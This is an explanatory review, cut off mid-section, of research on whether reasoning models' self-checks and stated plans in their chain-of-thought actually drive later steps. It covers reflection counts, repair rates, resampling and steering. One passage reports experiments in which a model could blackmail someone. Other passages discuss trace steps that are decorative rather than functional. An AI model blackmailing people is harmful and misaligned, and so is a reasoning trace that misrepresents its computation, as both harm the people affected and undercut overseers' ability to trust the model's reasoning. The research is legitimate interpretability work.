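# Do self-checks and stated subgoals in reasoning-model traces change what the model computes next?

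## What are self-checks and stated subgoals, and when do they do real work?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Like any language model, it produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a competition mathematics problem, it may write several thousand tokens of working, including a plan, some arithmetic, a "Wait, let me check that", a second attempt and an answer. This working is the model's trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) collected traces from one mid-sized model on ten hard mathematics problems, and they averaged 144 sentences.

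When a reasoning model writes a check or a plan in its trace, it may be using the check to find mistakes or following the plan, as readers tend to assume. It may also have already reached a result, with the checks and plans merely accompanying it. Reading the trace alone doesn't show which is happening, because the text looks the same in both cases.

### How written text feeds back into the model

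To produce one token, the network reads everything written so far, the question included, and computes which token should come next. The program appends that token and the network starts again on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else carries over from one step to the next. (Real systems store some intermediate values to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text.)

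Levy and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word before each reset. That person would write down partial results, because nothing else survives. Writing them down helps a model too, because one pass through the network can do only a limited amount of work, and later passes can build on a number written into the trace.

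A model can use a written note in later computation, but it doesn't have to. The original question is still in the context, so a later pass may recompute a quantity and give the note no weight. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) says that generated tokens supply extra computing steps and a lasting record, but that later computation may still ignore them. Levy and colleagues add that the text may not mean to the model what it means to a reader. A program could compute a number sequence correctly while storing every entry with 10 added, so an observer would read 11, 11, 12, 15 when the actual values are 1, 1, 2, 5. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might work inside a model as a signal for something other than reconsidering. This argument shows what could happen, but it doesn't estimate how often it happens in current models.

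### An invented trace

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 200 are divisible by 6 or by 8. The correct answer is 50. A model might write:

1. I have to count the numbers up to 200 that are divisible by 6 or by 8.
2. Plan: count the multiples of 6, then the multiples of 8, then take away the ones I counted twice.
3. 200 ÷ 6 is a little over 33, so there are 33 multiples of 6.
4. 200 ÷ 8 = 25, so there are 25 multiples of 8.
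5. The ones I counted twice are multiples of 24. 200 ÷ 24 is a little over 8, so there are 8.
6. 33 + 25 = 48, and 48 − 8 = 40. So the answer is 40.
7. Wait, let me check that sum. 33 + 25 is 58, so it should be 58 − 8 = 50.
8. Let me verify the overlap too. 24 × 8 = 192, and the next multiple, 216, is too big. So 8 is right.
9. The answer is 50.

Line 2 contains three stated subgoals, which are intermediate aims that the model writes in its trace: the multiples of 6, the multiples of 8, and the overlap. Lines 3 to 5 carry them out. Line 6 contains the slip and the first candidate answer. A candidate answer is a complete answer to the question that appears in the trace before the model finishes. Line 7 contains another, 50.

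Lines 7 and 8 are reflections, passages in which the model comments on, checks or reconsiders its own earlier reasoning. Markers are words that usually open a reflection, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Line 8 contains none of these words, which is one reason why counting "Wait" is a poor way to count checks.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides reflections into rechecks and rethinks. A recheck verifies a stated result without changing the approach, as lines 7 and 8 do. A rethink changes the approach or reopens an assumption. Line 7 would have been a rethink if it had read "Alternatively, I could split the range into blocks of 24 and count within a block". The boundary is fuzzy. A model might count by blocks only to check whether it gets 50 again, which verifies an old result with a new approach and could reasonably be classed as either.

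Rechecks also differ in their outcome. Line 7 is a corrective check because it replaces a wrong result with a right one, while line 8 is confirmatory and leaves the earlier result unchanged.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a reflection as everything between one candidate answer and the next. If the model had rechecked the 33 in line 3, Long and colleagues would have counted that as reflection, but Kang and colleagues would not, because no candidate answer had appeared yet. The two papers' percentages therefore measure somewhat different things.

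### Functional and decorative steps

The words "corrective" and "confirmatory" describe how a step reads, not whether it causally affects what follows. A step is functional if its content changes later steps or the answer, and decorative if a researcher could remove or alter it without changing either.

Neither distinction determines the other. The correction in line 7 would be decorative, however useful it looks, if the model would still answer 50 with that line deleted. The check in line 8 finds no error and changes nothing visible, but it would still be functional if a different result from the multiplication would have led the model to revise its overlap. The plan in line 2 is functional if a different plan would have changed the working in lines 3 to 5, and decorative otherwise.

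Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turn this into a number. They take the model's own final answer, right or wrong, and measure how much probability the model gives to that answer immediately after a given step, when they make it answer on the spot. Then they shift the numbers in the step slightly and measure again. The difference shows whether the step was necessary. They repeat the comparison after corrupting all the earlier steps as well, which tests whether the step can carry the answer without support. The "true-thinking score" is the average of the two differences, ignoring sign:

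score = ½ ( |difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps corrupted| )

Some made-up figures for line 8 show why the score tests a check with the earlier lines both intact and corrupted. With lines 1 to 7 intact, the model might give the answer 50 a probability of 0.98 after the proper check and 0.96 after a garbled one, a difference of 0.02. With the earlier lines corrupted, the probabilities might be 0.35 and 0.05, a difference of 0.30. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.16, so the check counts as one the model uses, even though the answer hardly depended on it in the undamaged trace.

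Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, score that low, and they are mixed in with steps that matter. The cut-off is a judgment call, and because the test only shifts numbers, it is most informative about steps that contain them.

### Why it matters whether training produces search or a habit

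Developers make reasoning models largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model samples many solutions to a problem and the training rewards only those with a correct final answer. Nobody grades the checks and plans themselves. Checks that respond to errors, and plans that constrain later steps, would raise the share of correct answers, so this training could in principle strengthen them until the model was conducting something like a goal-directed search. But the training also rewards phrases that contributed nothing to a correct solution. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, trace "wait" mostly to the data that models learn from before reinforcement learning begins. On that account, some of the checking language could be a habit copied from text in which people or earlier models really were checking.

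If the model is searching, checks should change more when there is an error to find, and changing a plan should change the work that follows from it. If checks and plans are habit, "let me verify" should appear about as often after sound steps as after faulty ones, and replacing a plan should have little effect. Deliberate-sounding prose doesn't show which is happening. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models playing a board game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, and warn that a trace can look like search without determining the chosen move. The same model may also search on some problems and follow habit on others, or do both within one trace.

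### What the evidence can and cannot show

The easiest evidence to collect comes from counting what happens in traces. Long and colleagues cut each trace into steps and had another model, GPT-5, label every step as reflective or not, then as recheck or rethink, then as corrective or confirmatory. Kang and colleagues used a language model to find the candidate answers and a rule-based program to mark them right or wrong. Human readers checked 100 of those traces and accepted 94% of the 426 extracted candidate answers. Labels that require more judgement are less reliable, and Kou and colleagues found that an automated judge of revisions can show the opposite trend from human labellers.

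Counts can show how common a behaviour is and how often an answer visibly changes, but not whether a check caused a change or whether a check with no visible result was useless. For example, Kang and colleagues report that over 90% of reflections leave the answer unchanged. A model that gets nine in ten answers right on its first attempt, and then checks each answer once with perfect reliability, would also leave nine in ten unchanged.

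Editing the text gives more direct evidence about causes. A researcher deletes a step, changes a number, or plants an error, then lets the model continue and compares the answers. *Understanding LLM Failures* sets out a sensible series of comparisons for one problem: a direct answer with no trace, the model's own trace, an inserted correct trace, a slightly corrupted one, and irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text is included because extra tokens might help a little whatever they contain.

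Editing a trace to test whether a step matters has two problems. Models often restore a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the deletion seem harmless. And a sentence that a researcher writes by hand is one the model would probably never have produced at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this second problem in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So, at least in decisions of this sort, a handwritten edit that changes nothing is only weak evidence that a step doesn't matter.

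Bogdan and colleagues instead use resampling, which means generating many continuations from one point in a trace and seeing how the answers are distributed. They ran 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they discarded continuations in which the model wrote much the same sentence again, then measured how much the two sets of answers differed.

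In one of their traces, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started toward 20, by counting four bits for each of the five digits. In its thirteenth sentence it began converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows that the chance of a correct answer jumps at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately, the method Zhao and colleagues also use, misses the jump because the model has not yet done the conversion.

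Resampling can also mislead. If several routes lead to the same answer, removing one changes little, so a step the model actually relied on in this trace will look unimportant. An effect on the answers also doesn't prove that the sentence's English meaning produced it, a concern Levy and colleagues raise.

The remaining approach is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from these activations, such as whether the model's latest result is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

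Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a step. It adds a vector to the activations during generation to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues built their vector by subtracting the average activation on decorative steps from the average on functional ones. In one test, they add it at a corrupted step that the model had ignored while answering correctly. If the answer becomes wrong, the intervention has forced the model to take the bad step into account. This shows that researchers can make the model rely on a step, but not how often it does so without steering.

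Researchers can also look at attention, the mechanism by which the network weights earlier tokens, or block it for a chosen sentence. Bogdan and colleagues did both, but note that high attention does not prove influence and that blocking attention gives the model a kind of input it never received in training. Their blocking results agreed in direction with their resampling results for 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, so different methods can easily disagree about which sentence mattered.

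### Whose traces researchers can read

All of this requires the raw trace, and work on activations also requires the network itself. The leading commercial developers provide neither. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking*, which documents Claude models up to Claude Fable 5.2, explains that a different model writes the reasoning summary users see, that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and that the newest models omit even the summary unless the user asks for it. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of models such as GPT-6.2 Astra but offers an optional summary. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, describes the same arrangement.

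A summary can't substitute for the full trace because it may drop a failed check or merge two checks, which makes counts taken from it unreliable. Users also can't edit the reasoning in a block whose text has been left out, because Anthropic's server ignores anything they write into the block before sending it back.

Chen and colleagues held a tournament among 27 models but could analyse the reasoning of only 14, because the proprietary models returned summaries without the intermediate steps. Most of the evidence on self-checks and subgoals therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, the smaller models trained on its traces, the Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many of the models tested have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematics problems with a single correct answer.

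## How often does checking change an answer already written?

When a reasoning model keeps going after writing an answer to a mathematics problem, it nearly always ends up with the same answer. The largest count comes from Kang and colleagues, who collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Four of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four learned mostly by imitating a stronger model's output.

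The problems came from five benchmarks. Sixty are from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American school contest whose answers are all whole numbers, and each model attempted each of them 32 times. The rest are from the easier AMC contest (83 problems, four attempts each), Olympiad Bench (675 problems, one attempt each) and MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark, one attempt each). So more than half of each model's traces are attempts at the 60 AIME problems.

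### Before and after the first answer

To find the candidate answers, Kang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, each trace with its lines numbered. Their instructions told it to list every line that stated an answer, or that left only a trivial last step such as taking a remainder, and to ignore whether the answer was right. After a program had marked the answers, they compared each candidate answer with the one before it. In the invented problem about multiples of 6 and 8, where the correct answer is 50, the five possible transitions would look like this:

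- right to right: 50, then 50 again
- wrong to the same wrong answer: 40, then 40 again
- wrong to right: 40, then 50
- wrong to a different wrong answer: 40, then 42
- right to wrong: 50, then 40

Kang and colleagues call the first two confirmatory and the wrong-to-right transition corrective. Over 90% of transitions were confirmatory, a pattern they found in every model and benchmark tested. The corrective share was mostly under 2%.

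These percentages need careful interpretation. "Confirmatory" includes repeating a wrong answer, which is a failed check if the model was checking at all. The instructions also told gpt-oss-120b to record every restatement, so "That gives 50. Therefore, the answer is 50" may count as a transition even though the model checked nothing in between. The percentages also count transitions, not traces, so if a check corrects a wrong answer and the model then repeats the right one five times, the trace contributes one correction and five confirmations.

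Corrections can also occur in a larger share of traces than of transitions, because a trace can contain several transitions. Qwen3-8B wrote about five candidate answers per trace, which gives about four transitions from one answer to the next. If 2% of those transitions were corrections, there would be about 8 corrections per 100 traces.

The accuracy figures avoid most of these problems because they compare only the first answer with the last. The table gives the averages Kang and colleagues report for each model, with the five benchmarks weighted equally.

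| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 5,061 | 894 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3,763 | 1,005 |
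| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Kang and colleagues report that 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens come after the first answer, and that these tokens raise accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The token averages in the table imply a somewhat lower share, about 15% to 41%. The accuracy gain is small for that many extra tokens, so they went on to test stopping traces early.

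The gain varies a lot between benchmarks, though. On AIME 2024, the text after the first answer changed accuracy by −1.2 to +2.1 points across models. On Olympiad Bench it added 3.4 to 8.6 points, with Magistral rising from 68.9% to 77.5%. Models may correct more answers on Olympiad Bench, or the marking may explain part of the gap. Many Olympiad Bench answers are expressions rather than whole numbers, and a marking program can reject a correct first answer that the model hasn't yet put into its final form.

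### Checks inside the working

Long and colleagues also counted checks made before the first complete answer, in traces from Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 problems. Reflective steps often made up around a third or more of all steps. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, depending on the benchmark, and about 85% to 95% of those were confirmatory.

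GPT-5 labelled the steps and was told to call one reflective only if it openly referred to the model's own reasoning, as in "I should check". The counts therefore exclude unannounced checks, such as when a model redoes a sum without saying so.

The confirmatory group also includes more than confirmations of correct results. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 sort rechecks into successful and unsuccessful repairs. A successful repair had to replace a wrong result with a right one and introduce no new mistake. Every other recheck counted as unsuccessful, including those that missed a real error, checked the wrong thing or made a new mistake, and the paper reports this unsuccessful group as confirmatory. Its 85% to 95% figure therefore includes both checks that had no error to find and checks that missed one.

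Within those definitions the labels look sound. A human expert labelled 1,000 of the reflections independently and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. Researchers usually correct such a figure for agreement by luck, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expert judged 54 of 482 rechecks to be corrective, about 11%, and GPT-5 labelled the same share corrective. Kappa was 0.81, on a scale where 0 means two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

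A second count in the same paper is much higher. To build a system that skips useless checks, Long and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out sentences that begin a recheck and then judge the whole passage around each one. In about 30% of the roughly 10,000 passages they kept, the check found an error or corrected a result. This count used different problems (from AIME and AMC contests before 2023) and excluded passages that GPT-5 couldn't classify, and the pool may not be a random sample. Judging whole passages also makes it more likely that a correction a few lines later is counted. I expect the unit of counting to affect the result, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

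### More checking on easier problems

Both groups found that models generally reflect more on easier problems. In all four models that Long and colleagues studied, the share of reflective steps was highest on MATH-500, whose problems are easier than the AIME's. Qwen3-8B's reflections on MATH-500 and AMC also included a larger proportion of rechecks. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B wrote 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, compared with 4.3 and 3.7 on the two AIME exams. Two of their eight models, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

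All eight models wrote fewer tokens after their first answer on MATH-500 than on either AIME paper. Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,300 on MATH-500, compared with about 3,700 on AIME. The text after the first answer still takes up a larger share of the trace on easy problems, because the working before it shrinks much more, from over 10,000 tokens to about 2,500. Checks on an easy problem are short, so a model can fit in several.

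Magistral's checking comes closest to a fixed routine. It wrote between 5,900 and 6,900 tokens after its first answer on every benchmark, while the working before that answer ranged from about 3,500 tokens on MATH-500 to 14,300 on AIME 2025. If the model checked more when it was less certain, the number of tokens after the first answer would probably vary more.

### Outside mathematics

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to science in *FoE*, short for "Forest of Errors", their term for how one mistake in a trace leads to others. They split each trace into complete solutions and compared the first with the later ones. The traces came from five open-weight models working on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

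When the first and later solutions were not both right, both were wrong in 75.4% to 82.8% of cases. A right first solution was followed by a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of these cases, and a wrong first solution by a right one in only 0.9% to 7.1%. Corrections were rarer on the science questions, where they made up at most 3.3% of cases for any model.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that later solutions do more harm than good. Their percentages overstate the harm because the total excludes first solutions that were right and stayed right. If a model were right both times on 60 of 100 problems, and the other 40 divided as Qwen3-8B's did on AIME 2025, about 6 would go from right to wrong, 32 would stay wrong and 2 would go from wrong to right. The later solutions would then have spoiled 6 of the 66 first solutions that were right, or 9%, compared with the published figure of 15.5% for Qwen3-8B.

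Another of their experiments counts against the conclusion. On seven models and five benchmarks, they stopped traces as soon as repeated probing gave a stable answer, and changed nothing else. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 points. If later solutions regularly replaced correct answers with wrong ones, stopping early should have raised accuracy by more than that.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a task further from mathematics, with no single right answer. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question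 had to have a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, be clear and fairly simple, and not copy an existing puzzle.

Three language-model judges scored each question, and a question failed if any judge objected. Only 59 of 256 questions passed at the first attempt. The models then had to explain what had gone wrong, write themselves advice and try again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the calculation kept every question that had already passed.

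When a second attempt failed, it failed for the same kind of reason 85% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would give about 75%, since most failures are of a few kinds. Telling a model to replace its failed questions, without any advice, worked about as well as giving it keywords or step-by-step instructions it had written. Only giving it its own explanations of the failures worked better on average, and that advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

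Answers did change here, often for the better, but much of the gain seems to have come from making a second attempt. The set-up is also quite different from a check inside a trace, because an outside judge had already found the fault and a separate prompt told the models to reflect. These results are evidence about how well models use criticism, but only indirect evidence about what "let me verify" does when a model writes it unprompted.

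### How far to trust the labels

Language models produced most of the labels behind these counts. In the test-question study, the model judges agreed only moderately with human graders (a kappa of 0.54), about as much as the two human graders agreed with each other before discussing their differences.

Kou and colleagues found that the choice of automated judge can reverse the measured trend in how often a model revises its reasoning. They took 60 sentences written by OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Some came from the model before reinforcement learning and some from late in that training. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed on whether it revised earlier reasoning. After weighting to match the full set of sentences, their labels put revisions at 1.3% before reinforcement learning and 15.9% late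 in it. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the automated judge, the rate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. With gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%, in line with the annotators' labels.

The judge that got the trend backwards still had a kappa of 0.64 against the panel, which many researchers would accept. Its mistakes were mostly in the earlier text, where it mistook many ordinary sentences for revisions. The audit is small, and the 95% interval around the panel's 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. In a separate audit of 40 passages, the same judge found only 27% of the revisions that the panel found.

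Kang and colleagues' counts are the least exposed to this problem, because spotting an answer takes less judgement than spotting a revision. But their human annotators saw only the candidate answers that the extractor had found, so this check couldn't reveal any answers the extractor had missed.

Long and colleagues used a far stronger judge than Qwen2.5-7B, and their human check supports the split between corrective and confirmatory rechecks. But the expert saw only steps that GPT-5 had already labelled reflective, so the check didn't test how common reflective steps are, or whether they are more common on easier problems. A judge that over-labels on one benchmark could by itself make them seem more common on easier problems. Kang and colleagues used a different method, and their figures show a similar pattern for six of eight models, which makes this explanation less likely.

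### What a perfect checker would look like

Even perfect labels would leave the main question open, because a reliable checker whose first answers are mostly right will mostly confirm them. According to Kang and colleagues' figures, with every trace weighted equally, DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answer was wrong about 12% of the time, and it made about 3.2 transitions per trace. If it had caught every wrong first answer, immediately replaced it with the right one and never changed a right answer to a wrong one, about 4% of its transitions would have been corrections and the other 96% confirmations.

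The same calculation gives a much higher ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its first answer was wrong in about 44% of traces, and it made only about 2.2 transitions per trace, so with flawless checking about 20% of its transitions would be corrections. A corrective share of around 2% would be half the ceiling for the strong model and a tenth of the ceiling for the weak one. No real model would reach these ceilings, since some problems are too hard for it, but they show that the raw percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many first answers were wrong.

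Long and colleagues print a trace in which a model counts the whole numbers up to 2003 that share no factor with a certain product. The model rechecks its figures one at a time, writes "Correct" after nearly every one, arrives at 1,233 and then writes "Wait, but let me check if that answer makes sense." Every figure is right, so we can't tell from this trace whether the model would have changed a wrong one.

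## How often does a check catch a real error?

A model that is usually right at first will mostly confirm its answers, so its repair rate and damage rate are better evidence of how well it checks than its confirmation rate. The repair rate, r, is the chance that a wrong first answer ends up right, and the damage rate, h, is the chance that a right first answer ends up wrong.

Let a be the share of traces with a right first answer and f the share with a right final answer. The right final answers are the right first answers that survived plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

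f = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

f − a = (1 − a)r − a·h

Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, it must have corrected 2 of the 20 wrong first answers in every hundred, so r, the share of wrong first answers it corrects, is 10%. If it changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses 0.8 points and has to correct 2.8 of the 20, so r is 14%.

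The two accuracies give only one equation for two unknowns, r and h, so they can't determine r. They do give its lowest possible value, which occurs when h is zero.

### What published accuracies imply

The table applies the formula to the average accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for their eight models. The third column assumes that checking never turns a correct first answer into a wrong one, and the fourth assumes that it does so for 2% of each model's correct first answers.

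| Model | First answer wrong (%) | Repair rate if h = 0 (%) | Repair rate if h = 2% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 21.2 | 11 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5 | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.7 | 7 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.8 | 19 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 8 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.7 | 15 | 23 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 18.0 | 17 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 10.9 | 14 | 30 |

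A damage rate (h) of about 2% is realistic in some cases. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AMC problems fell from 92.8% to 90.7%, so h must be at least 2.3% even if the model repaired nothing. That drop is only about seven of 332 traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about a dozen of 960 on AIME 2024, which gives a similar minimum.

The assumed damage rate, meaning the share of right first answers that become wrong, matters most for the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. It has about eight right first answers for every wrong one, so each extra percentage point of damage raises the repair rate implied by its accuracy by about eight points. Its repair rate could be 14% or 30%, depending on the damage rate, which is hard to see in the totals.

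The averages also combine benchmarks with very different repair rates. With no damage, none of the eight models repaired more than 9% of its wrong first answers on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, the same calculation gives between 29% and 67%. Qwen3-8B got 39 of those 500 problems wrong at first and finished with a net gain of 26 right answers. Wrong answers to easy problems may often be slips that a second look can fix, whereas a model that fails an AIME problem may have no working method for it. Marking may also explain some of the gap, because some MATH-500 answers are expressions, as on Olympiad Bench, and the program may count a tidied-up answer as a repair.

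These rates also cover everything a model does after its first answer, which may include several checks. Kang and colleagues measured single transitions from one answer to the next in two smaller models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning them on Qwen3-8B's traces. When the current answer was wrong, the next one was right 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. If each transition had an independent chance of repair and no repaired answer went wrong again, four transitions would repair about 14% to 22% of wrong answers.

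### Following a mistake through a trace

Many mistakes occur in the intermediate steps, but an answer key covers only the final answer. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses puzzles whose individual steps a program can grade. ZebraLogic puzzles give clues about who lives in which house. In the 24 Game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. PlanBench asks for a sequence of legal actions, such as moving blocks one at a time until they form a given stack. The main results come from 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B, which got 70% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, 78% of the 24 Games and 26% of the PlanBench tasks right.

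The analysis has three stages. In the first, the language model Qwen3.8-27B labels each step as one of seven operations: deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying a result, closing off a branch, committing to an answer, restating something, or making a remark with no content. It also rewrites the step's content in a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are recorded as the same fact.

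An ordinary program then replays these operations and builds a tree. Each node holds a result and everything the model established on the way to it, such as the houses it has filled in or the numbers it has not yet used. When the model tries a hypothesis, the program adds a new branch.

Finally, the program applies tests that the researchers call oracles. One determines whether a new result follows from the state at that node and the rules of the puzzle. Another determines whether the model can still reach a correct solution from the node, in which case the node is viable. A third determines whether a committed answer is correct and complete.

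In one 24 Game with the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10, Qwen3-8B computed 6 ÷ (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24. The second step is illegal because the model had already used the 8. Li and colleagues call this an infeasible derivation, a step that the model's established results don't permit. The model then checked its work and rejected the attempt, but only because the 4 was left over. It didn't mention reusing the 8.

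For each infeasible derivation, the researchers recorded whether the model ever checked the step again and, if so, whether the first check caught the error.

| Task | Never checked (%) | Caught by first check (%) | Passed by first check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 59.1 | 4.7 | 36.2 |
| 24 Game | 44.2 | 24.1 | 31.7 |
| PlanBench | 40.0 | 30.8 | 29.1 |

Qwen3-8B caught fewer than a third of these errors on every task, and it missed 40% to 59% of them because it never went back to check. When it did, the first check caught 11% of the errors on ZebraLogic, 43% on the 24 Game and 51% on PlanBench. These rates differ so much that an overall figure for how well the model checks its work would mean little.

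When the model checked a result again and nothing that result depended on had changed, its verdict flipped only 0.5% of the time on ZebraLogic, 0.8% on the 24 Game and 4.9% on PlanBench. Many of those results were presumably right, so the low flip rate doesn't by itself show that the repeated checks were missing errors. The model was more likely to change course after a flip. On ZebraLogic, it closed off a branch within ten steps after 71% of flipped verdicts, compared with 4% of unchanged ones. The gap was smaller on the other two tasks but in the same direction.

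Checks can also do harm. In 30% of traces, the model rejected at least one viable branch for a false reason. It never went back to the branch in 79% of cases on ZebraLogic, 82% on the 24 Game and 98.5% on PlanBench. In the median case, 37.5% of the trace's tokens came after the rejection and before any return to that branch. This overstates the waste, because the model may have been making progress elsewhere. Traces with a wrongful rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of similar length on the same task, so the harm seems to be mostly lost time.

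All these counts depend on the parsing model. On 120 traces with carefully prepared reference labels, it chose an acceptable operation for at least 89% of steps on each task, under a lenient rule that ignored distinctions the tree-building program doesn't need. It matched the exact content of a step roughly 78% to 85% of the time. The researchers used the same traces to develop the parser, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower.

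Expert reviewers examined 34 derivations labeled infeasible and confirmed 27 of them. If some of the other seven were sound, a check that passed them was correct, and the true catch rates would be a little higher than those in the table.

The study also covers only the Qwen3 family. The 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions showed the same kinds of failure, and infeasible derivations became rarer between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but not between 8 and 32 billion. Applying the method to another family would require retuning the parser, and applying it to open-ended mathematics would require a program that can tell whether a half-finished proof can still be completed.

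### Why a wrong step passes

About three quarters of infeasible derivations broke a constraint that the model had established within the previous ten steps. In one ZebraLogic trace, the model noted that clue 5 rules out house 5 for Bob and used this to reject placing Carol in house 4. Four steps later, it tried Carol in house 6 and concluded that Bob "must be adjacent, so in house5". It then correctly confirmed that this arrangement satisfied clue 13, but never went back to clue 5.

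A check can also repeat every calculation correctly and still miss the mistake. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an older and much weaker model, on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. In 67.1% of its wrong solutions, every equation was true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. The model multiplied the 16 eggs by the three she ate, subtracted three and four, doubled the result and got 82. Rechecking that arithmetic would confirm 82. A program that looked for internal inconsistencies flagged only 12% of the solutions with this kind of mistaken plan, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions.

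Finding an error is also only useful if the model can then fix it. Hegde works this out for a system that flags suspicious solutions and has the model try again. Let R be the chance that a retry repairs a flagged wrong solution, D the chance that it spoils a flagged right one, and π the share of flagged solutions that really are wrong. Retrying helps only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which means that

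π > D / (R + D)

The measured R was 12.3%. If D were, say, 3%, the flags would need to be right about 20% of the time for the retries to break even. The detector's flags were right 87.6% of the time, yet none of the retry policies improved accuracy significantly. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector, with the same number of retries, would have gained only 66 of 1,319 questions. The 12.3% isn't an estimate of what a modern reasoning model does when it checks itself, because an external program triggered these retries and they were largely fresh attempts at questions the model had just failed. But when a reasoning model rechecks a wrong answer, it may often be making a similar second attempt, with about the same chance of success.

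Some repairs in a reasoning trace don't depend on a check. Li and colleagues looked at traces from the 24 Game in which Qwen3-8B committed to an answer that contradicted the puzzle's rules or the model's own results. In 67% of cases, the answer had already passed a check. When the model later replaced such an answer, a failed check came before the change only 7% of the time. So the repair rates in the first table can't be credited entirely to checks that found an error.

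### When the model writes a correction

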